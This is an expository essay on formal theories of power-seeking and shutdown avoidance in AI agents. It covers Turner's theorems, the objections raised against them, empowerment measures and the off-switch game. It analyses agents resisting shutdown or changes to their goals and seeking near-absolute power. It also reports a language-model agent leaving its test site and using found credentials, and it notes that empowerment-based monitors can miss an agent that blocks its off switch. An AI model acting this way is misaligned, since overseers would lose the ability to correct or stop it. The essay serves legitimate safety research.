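Developers don't choose reward functions at random, and an agent may not learn the goal they intended. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) tried to account for both facts by considering all the reward functions under which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal, which they called the training-compatible goal set. Their example is CoinRun, a game in which researchers trained an agent to reach a coin that was always at the end of the level. The agent's behaviour in training was compatible with both the goal of getting the coin and the goal of reaching the end. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

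Suppose such an agent is in an unfamiliar state where it can either shut down or carry on, and it can't return to any state it visited in training. Its training then doesn't constrain the rewards of the states it can reach. We can swap the reward for shutdown with the reward for another of these states, and the new goal will still fit everything the agent did in training. If there are *n* suitable states to swap with, at least *n*/(*n* + 1) of the compatible goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown. For nine states, that is at least 90 per cent.

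A state is suitable if the agent can keep returning to it often enough that its discounted visits add up to more than 1. If the agent can stay in a state once it gets there, the state is suitable at a discount factor of 0.9 when it is at most 22 steps away. At 0.5, only states one step away are suitable. Patient agents therefore have more reason to avoid shutdown, as in the earlier theorems.

Krakovna and Kramar treat shutdown less favourably than Turner and colleagues did. In their model, an agent that shuts down receives the reward for that state only once, whereas in the 2021 model it keeps receiving the reward forever. Krakovna and Kramar also assume that no reward is negative. If the agent lost 1 unit of reward in every period it was on, it would do better to shut down.

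Krakovna and Kramar's largest assumption is that training picks a goal at random from the compatible set. CoinRun gives a reason to doubt this. Most compatible reward functions assign arbitrary values to levels the agent has never seen, so they would not send it anywhere in particular when the coin was moved. The actual agent kept doing something that had worked in training. They list random selection among the assumptions they would like future work to relax or investigate.

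### Turner's change of mind

Turner at first took the theorems as strong evidence of danger. In his dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022), he predicted that most possible formal objectives would give a highly intelligent AI an incentive to take over the world, and estimated about a 70 per cent chance that unaligned AI would wipe out humanity within fifty years.

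In May 2023 Turner added a note to the top of his blog post on the theory. He still thought the post's narrow technical claims were correct, but now considered it "practically irrelevant to alignment", the problem of getting AI systems to act on human purposes. He objected to the way the post treats reward functions as goals. As he and Tadepalli explained, many training methods use reward to adjust a neural network, which changes how the network behaves in other situations but doesn't necessarily make it try to maximise reward in them. Turner thought the work on retargetability treated reward functions more realistically.

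Recent papers cite the theorems cautiously. *The Veto Variable* (2026) says it is an open empirical question whether the most advanced trained systems internally represent shutdown as undesirable. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) concludes from the theorems that behaviour that looks like power-seeking can be optimal for an agent that places no value on power itself. That result doesn't depend on how neural networks learn, and Turner doesn't withdraw it in his note.

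### From avoiding shutdown to disempowering people

Thorstad's objections, published in June 2026, apply even if real agents behave like the ones in the model. The argument for catastrophic risk requires many agents to be likely to seek so much power that they would permanently disempower humanity. The theorems support a different claim, that agents will tend to avoid shutdown. This tendency would help explain why people couldn't stop an agent whose plan would disempower humanity, but not why the agent had such a plan.

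Saying that agents seek POWER does not help either. An agent with a lot of POWER is well placed to achieve its goals, and Thorstad notes that those goals might be to benefit humanity, drink green tea or save the whales.

Turner and colleagues only conjectured the missing step. They expected very patient agents to accumulate resources at the expense of everyone else, but acknowledged they didn't yet understand when agents that seek POWER would disempower others. Thorstad also cites Gallow's argument that an agent could lose options by disempowering people, because it would have fewer agents to interact with.

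An assumption about scarce resources might fill the gap. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* gives the example of one person who wants everything to be red and another who wants everything to be a cube. They could agree on red cubes, but if both projects might fail for lack of energy, they will probably come into conflict. An AI that can always use more energy would be in conflict with people for the same reason. Turner's blog post mentions an older formal argument that most resource-dependent goals favour extensive control over the future, but he considered it a big assumption that goals depend on resources in this way. The assumption is plausible for an agent that wants to prove as many theorems as possible, but much less so for an assistant that has to deliver a cup of coffee.

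An agent that avoids shutdown can also be dangerous even if it has no plan to take power. Developers expect to make mistakes, and they rely on being able to switch a system off and correct it. An agent with a slightly wrong goal could do much more harm if it prevented them from doing so. The amount of additional harm would depend on the goal, which the theorems don't specify, so Thorstad's objection to them is sound. Concluding that catastrophe would follow requires further evidence about what agents want and what they could gain. Tarsney argues that convergence predicts more about an agent's behaviour when the agent has a chance of near-absolute power.

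### Dreamland

In Thorstad's next objection, a designer replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states. The agent can move from any of these states to any other, but it can never leave Dreamland. In each state it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do in either room, so by the proposition on keeping options open, most reward functions favour going there.

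A designer can make the odds as uneven as they like by changing the number of states. Suppose an agent maximises average reward and can settle in shutdown or in any of three other states. If the rewards were independent and random, it would choose shutdown with a probability of 25 per cent. If 97 Dreamland states replaced shutdown, it would settle in Dreamland with a probability of 97 per cent.

A defender of the theorems could accept that agents will go to Dreamland, but then building Dreamland and teaching the agents about it would be an easy solution to the danger. Alternatively, the defender could say that a sophisticated agent would see that all the states in Dreamland are much the same and value them about equally. Thorstad has considerable sympathy with this answer, but it gives up the counting argument. The agent would treat a hundred states almost like one, so we could no longer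 predict its behavior from the number of states.

Turner and Tadepalli's work suggests a better defence, although they didn't discuss this example. In part of their analysis of Montezuma's Revenge, the reward depends on features of the final state, such as how many keys, swords, torches and amulets the player holds. Rearranging the values of these items changes which ones are worth fetching, but no rearrangement would make a thousand extra empty rooms more attractive. On this view, what matters is how many different combinations of valued features the agent can bring about, and Shutdown and Dreamland both offer very few.

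This defence saves the conclusion, but it needs a list of the features that agents are likely to care about, and the theorem doesn't include one. The list also affects how we should describe shutdown. If an agent wants to save whales, the number of whales still matters to its goal after the agent is switched off, so shutdown covers many states with different rewards. The agent can no longer help the whales, but it may lose very little if people are looking after them well.

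### Goals the agent could easily have had

Thorstad's last objection is that we learn little about an agent's actual goal from relabelled goals. He considers an agent in the eight-state environment that values shutdown at 3, both states in the left-hand room at 2, both in the right-hand room at 1, and everything else at 0. This agent should shut down. If we assume that it maximises average reward, shutdown is strictly the best place to end up in only about 19 per cent of the possible arrangements of these values, but the agent acts on its actual values.

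The count would still be informative if the agent could easily have ended up with one of the other arrangements. Thorstad replies with an analogy in which he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping these numbers gives the values of someone who would rob her, but luck is not the reason he lacks those values. Adding blackmail and murder to his options would greatly increase the number of arrangements that favour crime, but it would hardly increase the chance that he commits a crime.

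Krakovna and Kramar give the best formal answer to this, because they count only goals that fit the agent's training. In the analogy, they would hold Thorstad's attitude to robbery fixed if robbery had come up while he was growing up. But their argument assumes that his upbringing is no evidence of what he would do in an entirely new situation. Thorstad expects intelligent agents to generalise from imperfect training much as people do.

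We can put the disagreement into numbers. Suppose that nine out of ten compatible goals lead an agent to avoid shutdown, and let *w* be how many times more likely training is to produce any given goal that accepts shutdown than any given goal that avoids it. The probability that the agent accepts shutdown is then

*w*/(*w* + 9).

The probability is 10 per cent if *w* is 1, as Krakovna and Kramar assume, and 90 per cent if *w* is 81. The 9 comes from the theorem, but the probability also depends heavily on *w*, which one can estimate only by studying how training works.

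Neural network training is a well-known example of a very uneven weighting. Infinitely many curves pass through any ten data points, and nearly all of them swing wildly between the points, but neural networks often find smooth ones that predict new data well. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024), Turner rejected a similar argument, based on a count of possible goals, that training will produce an AI that only pretends to share its developers' goals. He thought the count provided almost no evidence.

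Thorstad suggests that *w* is large because language models already understand a good deal about morality. He asked GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up the research. It answered no, on the grounds that its goal would be to save lives and not to cause harm. This is weak evidence, since it shows how a model answers when asked about an obviously terrible plan. Turner's dissertation had already pointed out that an AI may know what people want and still not do it.

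Training could also make *w* smaller than 1. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes how this might happen. An agent with a harmful goal may behave well in training because it predicts that its supervisors would penalise anything else, so its good behaviour would be no evidence against such a goal. The high rewards the agent earns then strengthen the harmful goal along with the good behaviour.

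Developers have some influence over which of these possibilities occurs. Krakovna and Kramar's proof requires the shutdown state to be new to the agent, so that the reward for shutdown is free to vary. If developers regularly switch the agent off in training and reward it for accepting this, swapping the shutdown reward with another may no longer give a goal that fits the agent's behaviour. The proof then no longer applies, but the agent might still resist shutdown in a situation it regards as different, such as when people other than its developers want to switch it off.

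## Comparing option sets when the agent's goal is unknown

The theorems in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* concern agents that add up discounted rewards as they move between states. Tarsney wanted a more general account, because an agent might care only about the final outcome. He therefore used decision trees like the traveller's. Deciding whether one position in such a tree offers more options than another means comparing two sets of lotteries.

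The flexible train ticket was an easy case because its option set includes every option the fixed ticket offers. Most real choices open some options and close others, so it is much less clear how to compare their option sets.

### Drawing a utility function at random

Tarsney represents ignorance about an agent's goal by drawing its utility function at random, with each outcome given a utility between 0 and 1. The draw has to meet three conditions. It must treat all outcomes alike, so swapping the utilities of two outcomes always gives an equally likely function. It must not rule out any range of utility functions. And the chance that the agent is indifferent between all outcomes must be zero, since such an agent would have no goal. The utilities don't have to be independent of each other or spread evenly between 0 and 1.

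When one position ranks above another, what Tarsney calls weak convergence means that such an agent is at least as likely to choose the higher position as the lower one. Strict convergence means it is more likely to choose the higher one, and absolute convergence means it is practically certain to. Each has to hold for every draw that meets the conditions.

### Four ways to have more options

Two of Tarsney's four relations compare the option sets directly. The other two let us swap the names of outcomes first, as Turner and colleagues did with states. An agent that can guarantee itself the coast but not the mountains seems no more powerful than one that can guarantee itself the mountains but not the coast.

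| Relation | What the larger option set must contain | Convergence |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | Everything in the smaller set, and more | Strict |
| Interiority | The smaller set, with room to spare in every direction | Absolute |
| Relabelled inclusion | A relabelled copy of the smaller set, and more | Weak |
| Relabelled interiority | A relabelled copy, with room to spare in every direction | Strict |

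The flexible ticket is an example of inclusion, since it keeps the option of going home and adds the mountains. If both tickets have the same fare and agents' preferences are random, the half that prefer the mountains to home will strictly prefer the flexible ticket. The other half have no reason to favour either ticket. If they toss a coin, 75 per cent of all agents choose the flexible ticket, so most agents converge on it, but not all.

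To illustrate interiority, suppose one position lets an agent give any one of three outcomes a probability of 0.6, with 0.2 for each of the others. A second position lets it give any one of them up to 0.7, with 0.15 for each of the others. Whatever lottery the agent would choose in the first position, the second lets it shift a little more probability from an outcome it likes less to one it likes more. Every agent that isn't completely indifferent among the outcomes therefore prefers the second position. More money or computing power might have this effect if it helped with every goal, although Tarsney admits this is quite an idealisation.

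Relabelled inclusion is weaker than it looks. Suppose one position gives the coast with probability 1/2, the mountains with 1/3 and home with 1/6, and leaves the agent nothing to decide. A second position offers a choice between two lotteries:

- coast 1/3, mountains 1/2, home 1/6
- coast 1/6, mountains 2/3, home 1/6

Swapping the coast and the mountains turns the first position's only lottery into one of the second position's two, so the second position has more options. But home has the same probability in every lottery, so the agent's choice depends only on whether it prefers the coast or the mountains. Agents that prefer the coast choose the first position and agents that prefer the mountains choose the second, so the two positions are equally likely to be chosen. The extra lottery is useful only to agents that would choose the second position without it.

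This problem is solved if the larger set extends beyond its copy of the smaller set in every direction. A random agent is equally likely to prefer the smaller set or its relabelled copy. Some agents only slightly prefer the smaller set, and the extra room around the copy is enough to make them choose the larger set instead. A random agent is therefore more likely to choose the larger set, though one that strongly prefers an outcome the smaller set favours will still choose the smaller set.

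### Ruling out the worst or aiming for the best

Many pairs of positions don't stand in any of these four relations. Tarsney proved that when there are three or more outcomes, no ranking can compare every pair and still predict what random agents will do.

In one position, the agent can rule out any one outcome, and the other two then have a probability of 1/2 each. In the other, it can raise any one outcome to a probability of 3/5, which leaves 1/5 for each of the others. Suppose first that the agent finds two of the outcomes perfect and the third worthless, so their utilities are 1, 1 and 0. If it rules out the worthless outcome, its expected utility is 1. If it raises one of the good ones, it gets only

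3/5 + 1/5 = 4/5.

Suppose instead that the agent likes only one outcome, with utilities 1, 0 and 0. Ruling out a bad outcome gives it an expected utility of 1/2, while raising the chance of the good one gives it 3/5. A higher chance of its favourite outcome is therefore better for an agent that is hard to please, whereas an agent that is easy to please does better by ruling out the worst outcome.

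Neither easy-to-please nor hard-to-please agents favour any particular outcome in advance, and a permissible draw can consist almost entirely of either kind. The first position is better for easy-to-please agents, and the second is better for hard-to-please ones. Ranking either position higher would therefore be wrong for one of these draws, and ranking them as equal would also be wrong.

We can find where the preference changes by giving the best outcome a utility of 1, the worst 0 and the middle one *m*. Ruling out the worst gives an expected utility of (1 + *m*)/2, and raising the chance of the best gives (3 + *m*)/5, so the agent should rule out the worst whenever *m* is above 1/3. If the three utilities were independent and every value between 0 and 1 were equally likely, two-thirds of agents would rule out the worst. Such predictions require an assumption about how agents come to have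 their goals.

A numerical measure of power can't avoid the problem. Tarsney mentions one natural candidate, which takes the highest probability that the agent can give to each set of outcomes and averages these probabilities over all the sets. This measure scores the first position at about 0.69 and the second at 0.65, but agents that are hard to please still choose the second. POWER also gives every position a number, but only after someone chooses a distribution of reward functions to average over.

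### Why near-absolute power is different

Absolute power is the ability to bring about any outcome for certain. An agent with absolute power can obtain every possible lottery, so no agent, whether easy or hard to please, would do better in another position. Nobody is likely to have absolute power, but Tarsney points out that expected utility changes smoothly with the option set, so nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive.

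Suppose an agent can give any one of the three outcomes a probability of 95 per cent, with the rest split equally between the other two. Every agent prefers this to being able to raise an outcome's probability to 3/5. An agent would rather be able to rule out an outcome only if *m* is above about 0.95, and even then it would gain at most 0.025.

How much an agent would risk for absolute power depends on what it already has. If it has no control and all three outcomes are equally likely, its prospects are worth (1 + *m*)/3. A gamble that gives it absolute power with probability *q*, and the worst outcome otherwise, is worth *q*, so every agent in this position should take the gamble if *q* is above 2/3. An agent that can already rule out the worst outcome has prospects worth (1 + *m*)/2. If *m* is 0.9, it should gamble only if *q* is above 0.95.

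Tarsney expects near-absolute power to tempt most agents unless their prospects are already very good or the downsides of pursuing it are very large. But he thinks convergence may be of little use for predicting what AI agents will do in a world like today's, where even the most powerful people have nothing close to absolute power and pursuing it is risky.

### Gallow's three biases

In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), Gallow also draws an agent's goals at random, but is more sceptical about what follows. His model gives a value to each "world", a complete way that things could turn out. Every world has the same expected value, values above and below that average are equally likely, and the values of different worlds are independent. He also assumes that a world includes what the agent did, so different acts never lead to the same world.

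Under the last assumption, one option set can't include another. Suppose one position leads only to *x*, while another lets the agent choose between *x* and *y*. In Tarsney's model, the second position can't be worse. In Gallow's, reaching *x* from the first position and reaching *x* from the second are different worlds, and the agent might prefer reaching it from the first. If all three worlds have the same distribution of values, the second position offers the best one with probability 2/3.

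Gallow proves that an agent making a single choice between two acts is equally likely to prefer either. When there are more acts or later decisions, he finds three biases.

The first is towards acts that leave less to chance. An act that leads to one world for certain is worth whatever that world is worth, which may be very good or very bad. An act that might lead to any of a thousand worlds is nearly always worth about the average. If values follow a normal distribution, the spread in an act's expected utility across random agents is proportional to

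√(*p*₁² + *p*₂² + …),

where the *p*s are the probabilities of the worlds it might lead to. The square root is 1 for a sure outcome, 0.71 for a coin toss and 0.5 for four equally likely worlds. Acts with a wider spread are more often the best available, and also more often the worst. Suppose an agent can choose between two sure outcomes and one act that is worth almost exactly the average. It takes the unpredictable act only if both sure outcomes are below average, which has a probability of 25 per cent. Gallow proves that no act in a choice between three can have a lower probability than this.

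The second bias is towards keeping one's own desires. Suppose an agent can either keep its desires and later choose between *a* and *b*, or change them so that it will certainly choose *a*. If it keeps them, it gets whichever of two worlds it prefers, and if it changes them, it gets a third. If the values of the three worlds have the same distribution, the agent keeps its desires with probability 2/3. Gallow considers this the most plausible item on Bostrom's list. He allows that such an agent may be unlikely to let people shut it down to change its desires.

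The third bias is towards acts that allow more choices later. Suppose an agent is offered ten different prizes, one a day, and the game ends once it takes one. If its preferences are random, there is a 90 per cent chance that it likes one of the later prizes best and so waits on the first day. Waiting has no quasi-option value here, because the agent knows all ten prizes from the start and gains no information by waiting.

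### Why more choices may not mean more power

The first and third biases can have opposite effects. Suppose that one path leads to a choice between two sure outcomes and another to a choice between ten. If all the values have the same distribution, the agent takes the second path with probability 10/12, or 83 per cent. But if each of the ten options is so unpredictable that it is worth almost exactly the average, the agent takes the second path only when both sure outcomes on the first are below average, and the probability falls to 25 per cent.

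When Gallow posted a draft of *Instrumental Convergence?* online for comments, he told a reader that both biases apply to power-seeking plans. There are many such plans, because an early gain in power can be followed up in many ways, but they also leave more to chance. He had "no idea" which bias would be stronger in the reader's example.

The third bias doesn't favour survival either. Gallow imagines an agent that can either stay safe, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. Each time it survives, it faces the same choice again. If there are at most five rounds, the agent has six possible plans, and five of them begin with roulette. An agent equally likely to adopt any plan would probably play. Playing makes more choices possible but doesn't guarantee them, and an agent that wanted to stay in control would need that guarantee.

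Gallow also points out that an act can be more likely than its alternatives without being likely. For example, people asked to name a number up to a billion say 500,000,000 more often than 456,034, but hardly anyone says either. He also doubts that extra options are always worth having, since choosing among them takes effort and can cause resentment.

The reader of the draft objected that Gallow was comparing the wrong things. Two particular plans may be equally likely to beat each other even if nearly all the best plans begin with the same step. To adapt the reader's example, suppose an agent has ten turns to set a dial that runs from −1 to 1 and starts at 0. Each turn normally moves the dial by up to 0.01. If the agent spends the first turn building a motor, each later turn can move it by up to 0.1. Without the motor, the dial can't get beyond 0.1 in either direction. If the agent is equally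 likely to want any position, there is a 90 per cent chance that building the motor first is best.

This is a good argument that technology is a convergent goal, but it assumes that an agent that wants the dial at 0.5 would also be fairly happy with 0.49. Gallow's model treats the values of those two positions as independent. Other readers called this independence unrealistic, and they seem right about agents whose goals concern quantities such as money or paperclips. But independence allows for an agent that simply dislikes building motors, which a model of final dial positions leaves out.

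Tarsney also replied to Gallow, who had written that if power means the ability to pursue one's ends without incurring costs, then of course it is useful, but so are free birthday candles. Tarsney accepts that his results on inclusion and interiority are elementary, but denies that this makes them uninteresting, since they imply that agents may accept a cost or a risk to gain power, as in the gamble for absolute power. They also cover several of the goals on the usual lists. An agent that survives can usually do nothing and get what it would have got by dying, so its option set includes the only lottery it would have if it died, along with others. An agent that receives free information can ignore it, so the information never shrinks its option set.

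The argument about survival depends on treating "alive but idle" as the same outcome as "dead", which Gallow's model doesn't allow. Tarsney concedes that no goal would be absolutely convergent if agents could have arbitrary preferences about their own actions. But if we know nothing about those preferences, an aversion to seeking power is no more likely than an attraction to it, so he thinks weak and strict convergence may still hold. In both models, a random agent is more likely to choose the position with more later choices, other things being equal. Most of the disagreement is about the size of this effect, and neither model covers how often real positions differ only in the number of later choices.

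### Empowerment

Empowerment, proposed by Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, measures an agent's options without reference to its goals. It resembles a maxim of Heinz von Foerster's, quoted in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014): "I shall act always so as to increase the total number of choices".

In symbols, if *A* is what the agent does and *S* is what it later senses, empowerment is

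the maximum of *I*(*A*; *S*) over all probability distributions for *A*.

Here *I*(*A*; *S*) is the mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing the action reduces uncertainty about the later state. Two buttons that reliably produce different results give an agent one bit, but only about 0.53 bits if each button produces the other's result a tenth of the time. An agent in front of a slot machine with a thousand possible results has an empowerment of zero if nothing it does affects which one comes up. So the measure counts only outcomes the agent can select. It also measures the influence an agent could have, and Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) write in *Empowerment* that an agent that maximises empowerment doesn't have to use the influence it gains.

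Tarsney's impossibility result applies to empowerment because empowerment gives every position a number. A position where an agent can rule out one of three outcomes has an empowerment of 0.58 bits, while a position where it can raise the probability of one outcome to 3/5 has only 0.21 bits. The hard-to-please agent still chooses the second position, despite its lower empowerment.

Two starting points can also have the same empowerment but different POWER. Suppose a tourist changes trains in either Lyon or Milan and ends up in either Paris or Rome. In the first railway network, the train from Lyon goes only to Paris and the train from Milan only to Rome. In the second, both cities have trains to both destinations. In either network, the tourist can reach two places after one step and two after two steps, so empowerment is one bit in both. But in the second network, the tourist can choose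 the stopover and the destination independently. With random rewards and a discount factor of 0.5, the starting point's POWER is 0.62 in the first network and 0.67 in the second. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* gives a more complex version of this example in an appendix and suggests that empowerment could be fixed by measuring the agent's influence over its whole path.

*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) uses a definition of this kind to measure the empowerment of a person who shares an environment with a robot. The definition counts information about the whole sequence of states and lets the person observe each state before acting again. Under it, empowerment is two bits in the second railway network and still only one bit in the first.

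### Measuring language-model agents

Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, adapted empowerment to agents that read and write text. Their "effective empowerment" uses the actions an agent actually takes, rather than the best possible distribution of actions, as in the original definition. It measures how much knowing the agent's latest action, in addition to its present state, improves predictions of a later state. Because the same state can be described in many ways, they trained neural networks to assign similar numbers to descriptions with similar meanings. The estimates closely tracked the true values in small puzzles where those values could be calculated.

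Effective empowerment is a proposed measure of an agent's general ability that doesn't require setting it tasks. A study on WebArena, a set of imitation websites for testing agents, compared four models, including GPT-4o and o3. On three of the four sites, models with higher empowerment tended to earn more reward, with rank correlations between 0.83 and 0.94. There was no such relationship on the shopping site, where success may have depended more on reasoning about prices than on navigating the site. When results from all the sites were pooled, the correlation was only 0.39.

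Some high empowerment scores came from useless activity. On the imitation of Reddit, one model left the test site for the real internet in 40 per cent of its runs, which raised its empowerment but didn't help with its tasks. In a customer-service test, smaller models scored higher than a larger one because they invented invalid commands that produced a variety of error messages. As in Thorstad's Dreamland, an agent can have many distinct states to choose from and little reason to prefer one over another.

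In the experiment closest to power-seeking, the agent had to find a hidden username and password on a website before it could do its tasks. GPT-4o, with a memory of its previous step, logged in in 137 of 182 runs. Typing valid details scored an average of 0.27 bits, compared with −0.09 for invalid ones. (The estimate can be negative, although true mutual information can't.) The method gave no reward for logging in and included no information about the importance of passwords. Song and colleagues suggest that monitors could use the method to notice when an agent gains more access than its operators intended.

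This kind of monitor can miss an agent that predictably keeps its options open, because effective empowerment depends on the agent's behaviour varying. If an agent always does the same thing in a given state, an observer learns nothing new from seeing its action, so the score for that state is zero. A chess robot that always blocked its off switch would score zero at that moment, however many options it kept open by doing so.

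## Whose uncertainty gives options their value

The firm in the project example waits because it doesn't know what the project will pay and expects to find out. A desert plant holds back seed because the weather varies, and its lineage does better if some of the seed avoids a drought. The agent in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* may know its world and its goal perfectly. The phrase "most reward functions" refers to goals the agent might have had instead. All three keep options open, but they differ in what they would give up to do so.

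### A room and a hall

Suppose an agent must enter either a room or a hall, and can't come out again. The room leads to one outcome, while the hall offers a choice of two. The values of the three outcomes are independent random numbers between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The better of two such numbers averages 2/3 and a single one averages 1/2, so the hall is worth 1/6 more on average.

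If agents know all three values before they choose, two-thirds of them have their favourite outcome in the hall and go there. The rest choose the room and would give up nothing to enter the hall. An agent that chooses the hall would give up at most the difference between the hall's better outcome and the room's, which averages 3/8. It would give up just as much if the hall contained only its favourite outcome, because having a second outcome to choose from there is worth nothing to it.

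Now suppose that agents learn the values only after they enter. They all expect 2/3 from the hall and 1/2 from the room, so they all choose the hall and would give up as much as 1/6 in value to do so. These agents do value the choice of outcomes, since they would give up nothing to enter a hall with only one.

Agents that never learn the values have to pick blindly in the hall, so they expect 1/2 in either place. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) point out in *The Off-Switch Game* that, in general, an agent that can't learn more about its reward function behaves exactly as if it had the average one.

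An entry fee shows the difference between these agents. The table gives the share of each kind that would choose the hall.

| Fee for the hall | Know the values | Will learn them inside | Will never learn them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67% | 100% | Indifferent |
| 0.1 | 57% | 100% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 47% | 0% | 0% |

An engineer who knew only that the hall had an average advantage of 1/6 couldn't predict which column would apply. That advantage is also the difference in POWER between the two places, if the agent can stay with its chosen outcome forever. An agent would value the hall 1/6 more than the other place only if it, too, didn't know which column applied and expected to find out before choosing.

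An agent that expects to learn the values may also prefer to stay outside, though one that already knows them gains nothing by waiting. If the learning agent could find out the values before entering, it would get the best of three outcomes, which averages 3/4. It would therefore accept a loss of up to 1/12 to wait, even though the hall already offers more than the room.

A plant lineage can benefit from the hall without learning anything. Suppose the outcomes are patches of ground whose values change at random every year, and each seed produces a number of offspring equal to four times its patch's value. With one patch, the lineage multiplies by 2 on average, but its geometric mean growth is only 1.47. If it divides its seed equally between two patches, the average is still 2 and the geometric mean rises to 1.79. The lineage would therefore do better in the long run with two patches, even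 if dividing the seed reduced its offspring by 17 per cent each year. A planner who wanted only the highest average would not give up any offspring for the second patch.

### What a preference for larger menus reveals

An observer who sees an agent pay for extra options can ask what the agent must believe. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied people who first choose a menu and later choose one item from it. He assumed that a menu is always at least as good as any smaller menu it contains. He also assumed that if some extra items add nothing to a menu, they still add nothing after the menu has grown in other ways. He proved that anyone who meets these conditions ranks menus as if uncertain about their own future tastes. In symbols, the value of a menu *A* is

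*V*(*A*) = the sum, over possible tastes *s*, of the highest *U*(*b*, *s*) for any item *b* in *A*.

Suppose a traveller values a ticket to the coast at 7, a ticket to the mountains at 7, and a ticket that allows either at 9. If the traveller were certain of their tastes, they would also value the flexible ticket at 7. The extra 2 makes sense if they are equally likely to end up in either of two moods, one in which the coast is worth 10 and the mountains 6, and one in which the coast is worth 4 and the mountains 8. They would choose the coast in the first mood and the mountains in the second, so the flexible ticket is worth the average of 10 and 8, which is 9.

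The same three prices also fit a traveller who has only a 25 per cent chance of being in the first mood but values everything at twice the original amount in that mood and two-thirds of the original amount in the other. Sadowski (2013) observes in *Contingent preference for flexibility* that standard models of this kind can't separate tastes from beliefs. His own model separates them by letting the choice of menu depend on observable circumstances. The uncertainty need not be about tastes. *Scrutiny and Conservatism* (2026) notes that people may also want flexibility because they expect to learn a fact about the world, as the planner with the botanists' survey does.

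Kreps's theorem shows only that an agent chooses as if it were uncertain about its future tastes. An agent that simply prefers the menu with the most items may have no tastes to discover, yet its choices fit his formula perfectly, because they match those of someone who will eventually want exactly one item, with each item equally likely. An agent that maximises empowerment in a fully predictable world likewise ranks positions by how many states it can reach from them.

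POWER has the same form as Kreps's formula, with reward functions in place of tastes, so an agent that maximised POWER would act as if it were unsure of its reward function. But the agents in the power-seeking theorems maximise their own reward, so Kreps's theorem doesn't justify describing them as uncertain. If such an agent knows it wants the coast, it ranks menus by their best item and won't give anything up to add the mountains.

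Later choices can help test the interpretation. *Preference for Flexibility and Random Choice* (Ahn and Sarver, 2013) combines people's preferences over menus with how often they later pick each item, and characterises the case in which people correctly predict their own choices. If our traveller bought the flexible ticket a hundred times and went to the coast every time, uncertainty about tastes would be a poor explanation, or at least the traveller would have the probabilities wrong. The paper also covers the opposite mistake, in which people completely overlook tastes they turn out to have.

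Gorno and Natenzon, in *Subjective ambiguity and preference for flexibility*, proved that any consistent preference for larger menus can be represented as extreme pessimism, where the person judges each menu by its worst case. Such a preference therefore doesn't show that the person is averaging over possible tastes. An observer who wants to know how much an AI agent would give up for flexibility has to vary the sacrifice required and the information the agent expects, and watch what it does with the options it keeps.

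### Why a robot might keep its off switch

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' off-switch game models a robot whose goal is to do what is best for a particular person. The robot doesn't know exactly what that is and expects to learn more from the person. It can act immediately, switch itself off, or announce its plan and let the person decide whether to switch it off.

Suppose the action is worth 40 or −20 to the person with equal probability, and switching off is worth 0. These are the project example's payoffs after subtracting the cost of 80. Acting immediately is worth 10. If the person knows which case is true, they will allow the good action and stop the bad one, so deferring is worth

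0.5 × 40 + 0.5 × 0 = 20.

The robot would therefore give up as much as 10 to keep its off switch working. The person's decision gives the robot information, as the news does for the firm, except that here the robot loses nothing by waiting. If asking the person took long enough to reduce the payoff by 12, the robot would act without asking.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that a robot of this kind never does worse by deferring to a person who always makes the right decision. It does strictly better if it thinks the action could be either good or bad. For any set of beliefs, the advantage of deferring is the smaller of the expected gain from cases where the action is good and the expected loss from cases where it is bad. In the example these are 20 and 10, so the advantage is 10.

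The advantage of deferring shrinks as the robot becomes more confident. If it thinks the action is good with probability *p*, and *p* is at least 1/3, deferring is better by 20(1 − *p*). The advantage is 2 when *p* is 90 per cent and 0.2 when it is 99 per cent. A robot that is certain has no reason to prefer deferring, but no reason to avoid it either if the person never makes mistakes.

Uncertainty makes the robot defer only because the person's decision depends on what the robot is uncertain about. If lightning operated the switch, the robot would do at least as well by deciding for itself whether to act or switch off. The robot also has to care about what the person wants. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) points out that getting an AI to care about this is a difficult open problem, and instead proposes a way to modify any goal so that the agent accepts changes to it.

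Suppose Omohundro's chess robot became unsure whether its real goal was to play chess or draughts. It would have reason to keep both sets of pieces and to look for evidence about which game it should play. If the roboticist reached for the off switch because the robot was too noisy, that would give it no such evidence, and once off it couldn't play either game. Uncertainty about its goal gives an agent reason to listen to people only if they know something relevant about that goal.

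Treating goals like other unknown facts also raises a theoretical difficulty. In *The Value of Normative Information*, Russell (2021) found that one can't consistently hold both that learning ordinary facts leads to better decisions and that learning what one ought to value does too. A designer therefore can't assume that every theorem about the value of information applies to a morally uncertain agent.

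### When the person makes mistakes

Suppose that the person makes the wrong decision with probability *e*, whether the action is good or bad. With even odds, deferring is worth 20 − 30*e*, so the robot should defer if the person is wrong less than a third of the time. At other values of *p* above 1/3, it should defer only if

*e* < (1 − *p*)/(1 + *p*).

A robot that is 90 per cent confident should tolerate an error rate of about 5 per cent, and one that is 99 per cent confident should tolerate only 0.5 per cent.

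Hadfield-Menell and colleagues considered a person who is more likely to make a mistake when little is at stake. If the robot's belief about the action's value follows a normal distribution with mean *μ* and variance *σ*², the advantage of deferring is

*σ*² × *S* − |*μ*| × *C*.

Here *S* is the average rate at which the person's chance of approving rises with the action's value, and *C* is the probability that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is large when the robot is uncertain and the person's decisions track the action's value. The second term is what the robot would lose on average if the interruptions were random. In the paper's example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone should not offer the toddler an off switch.

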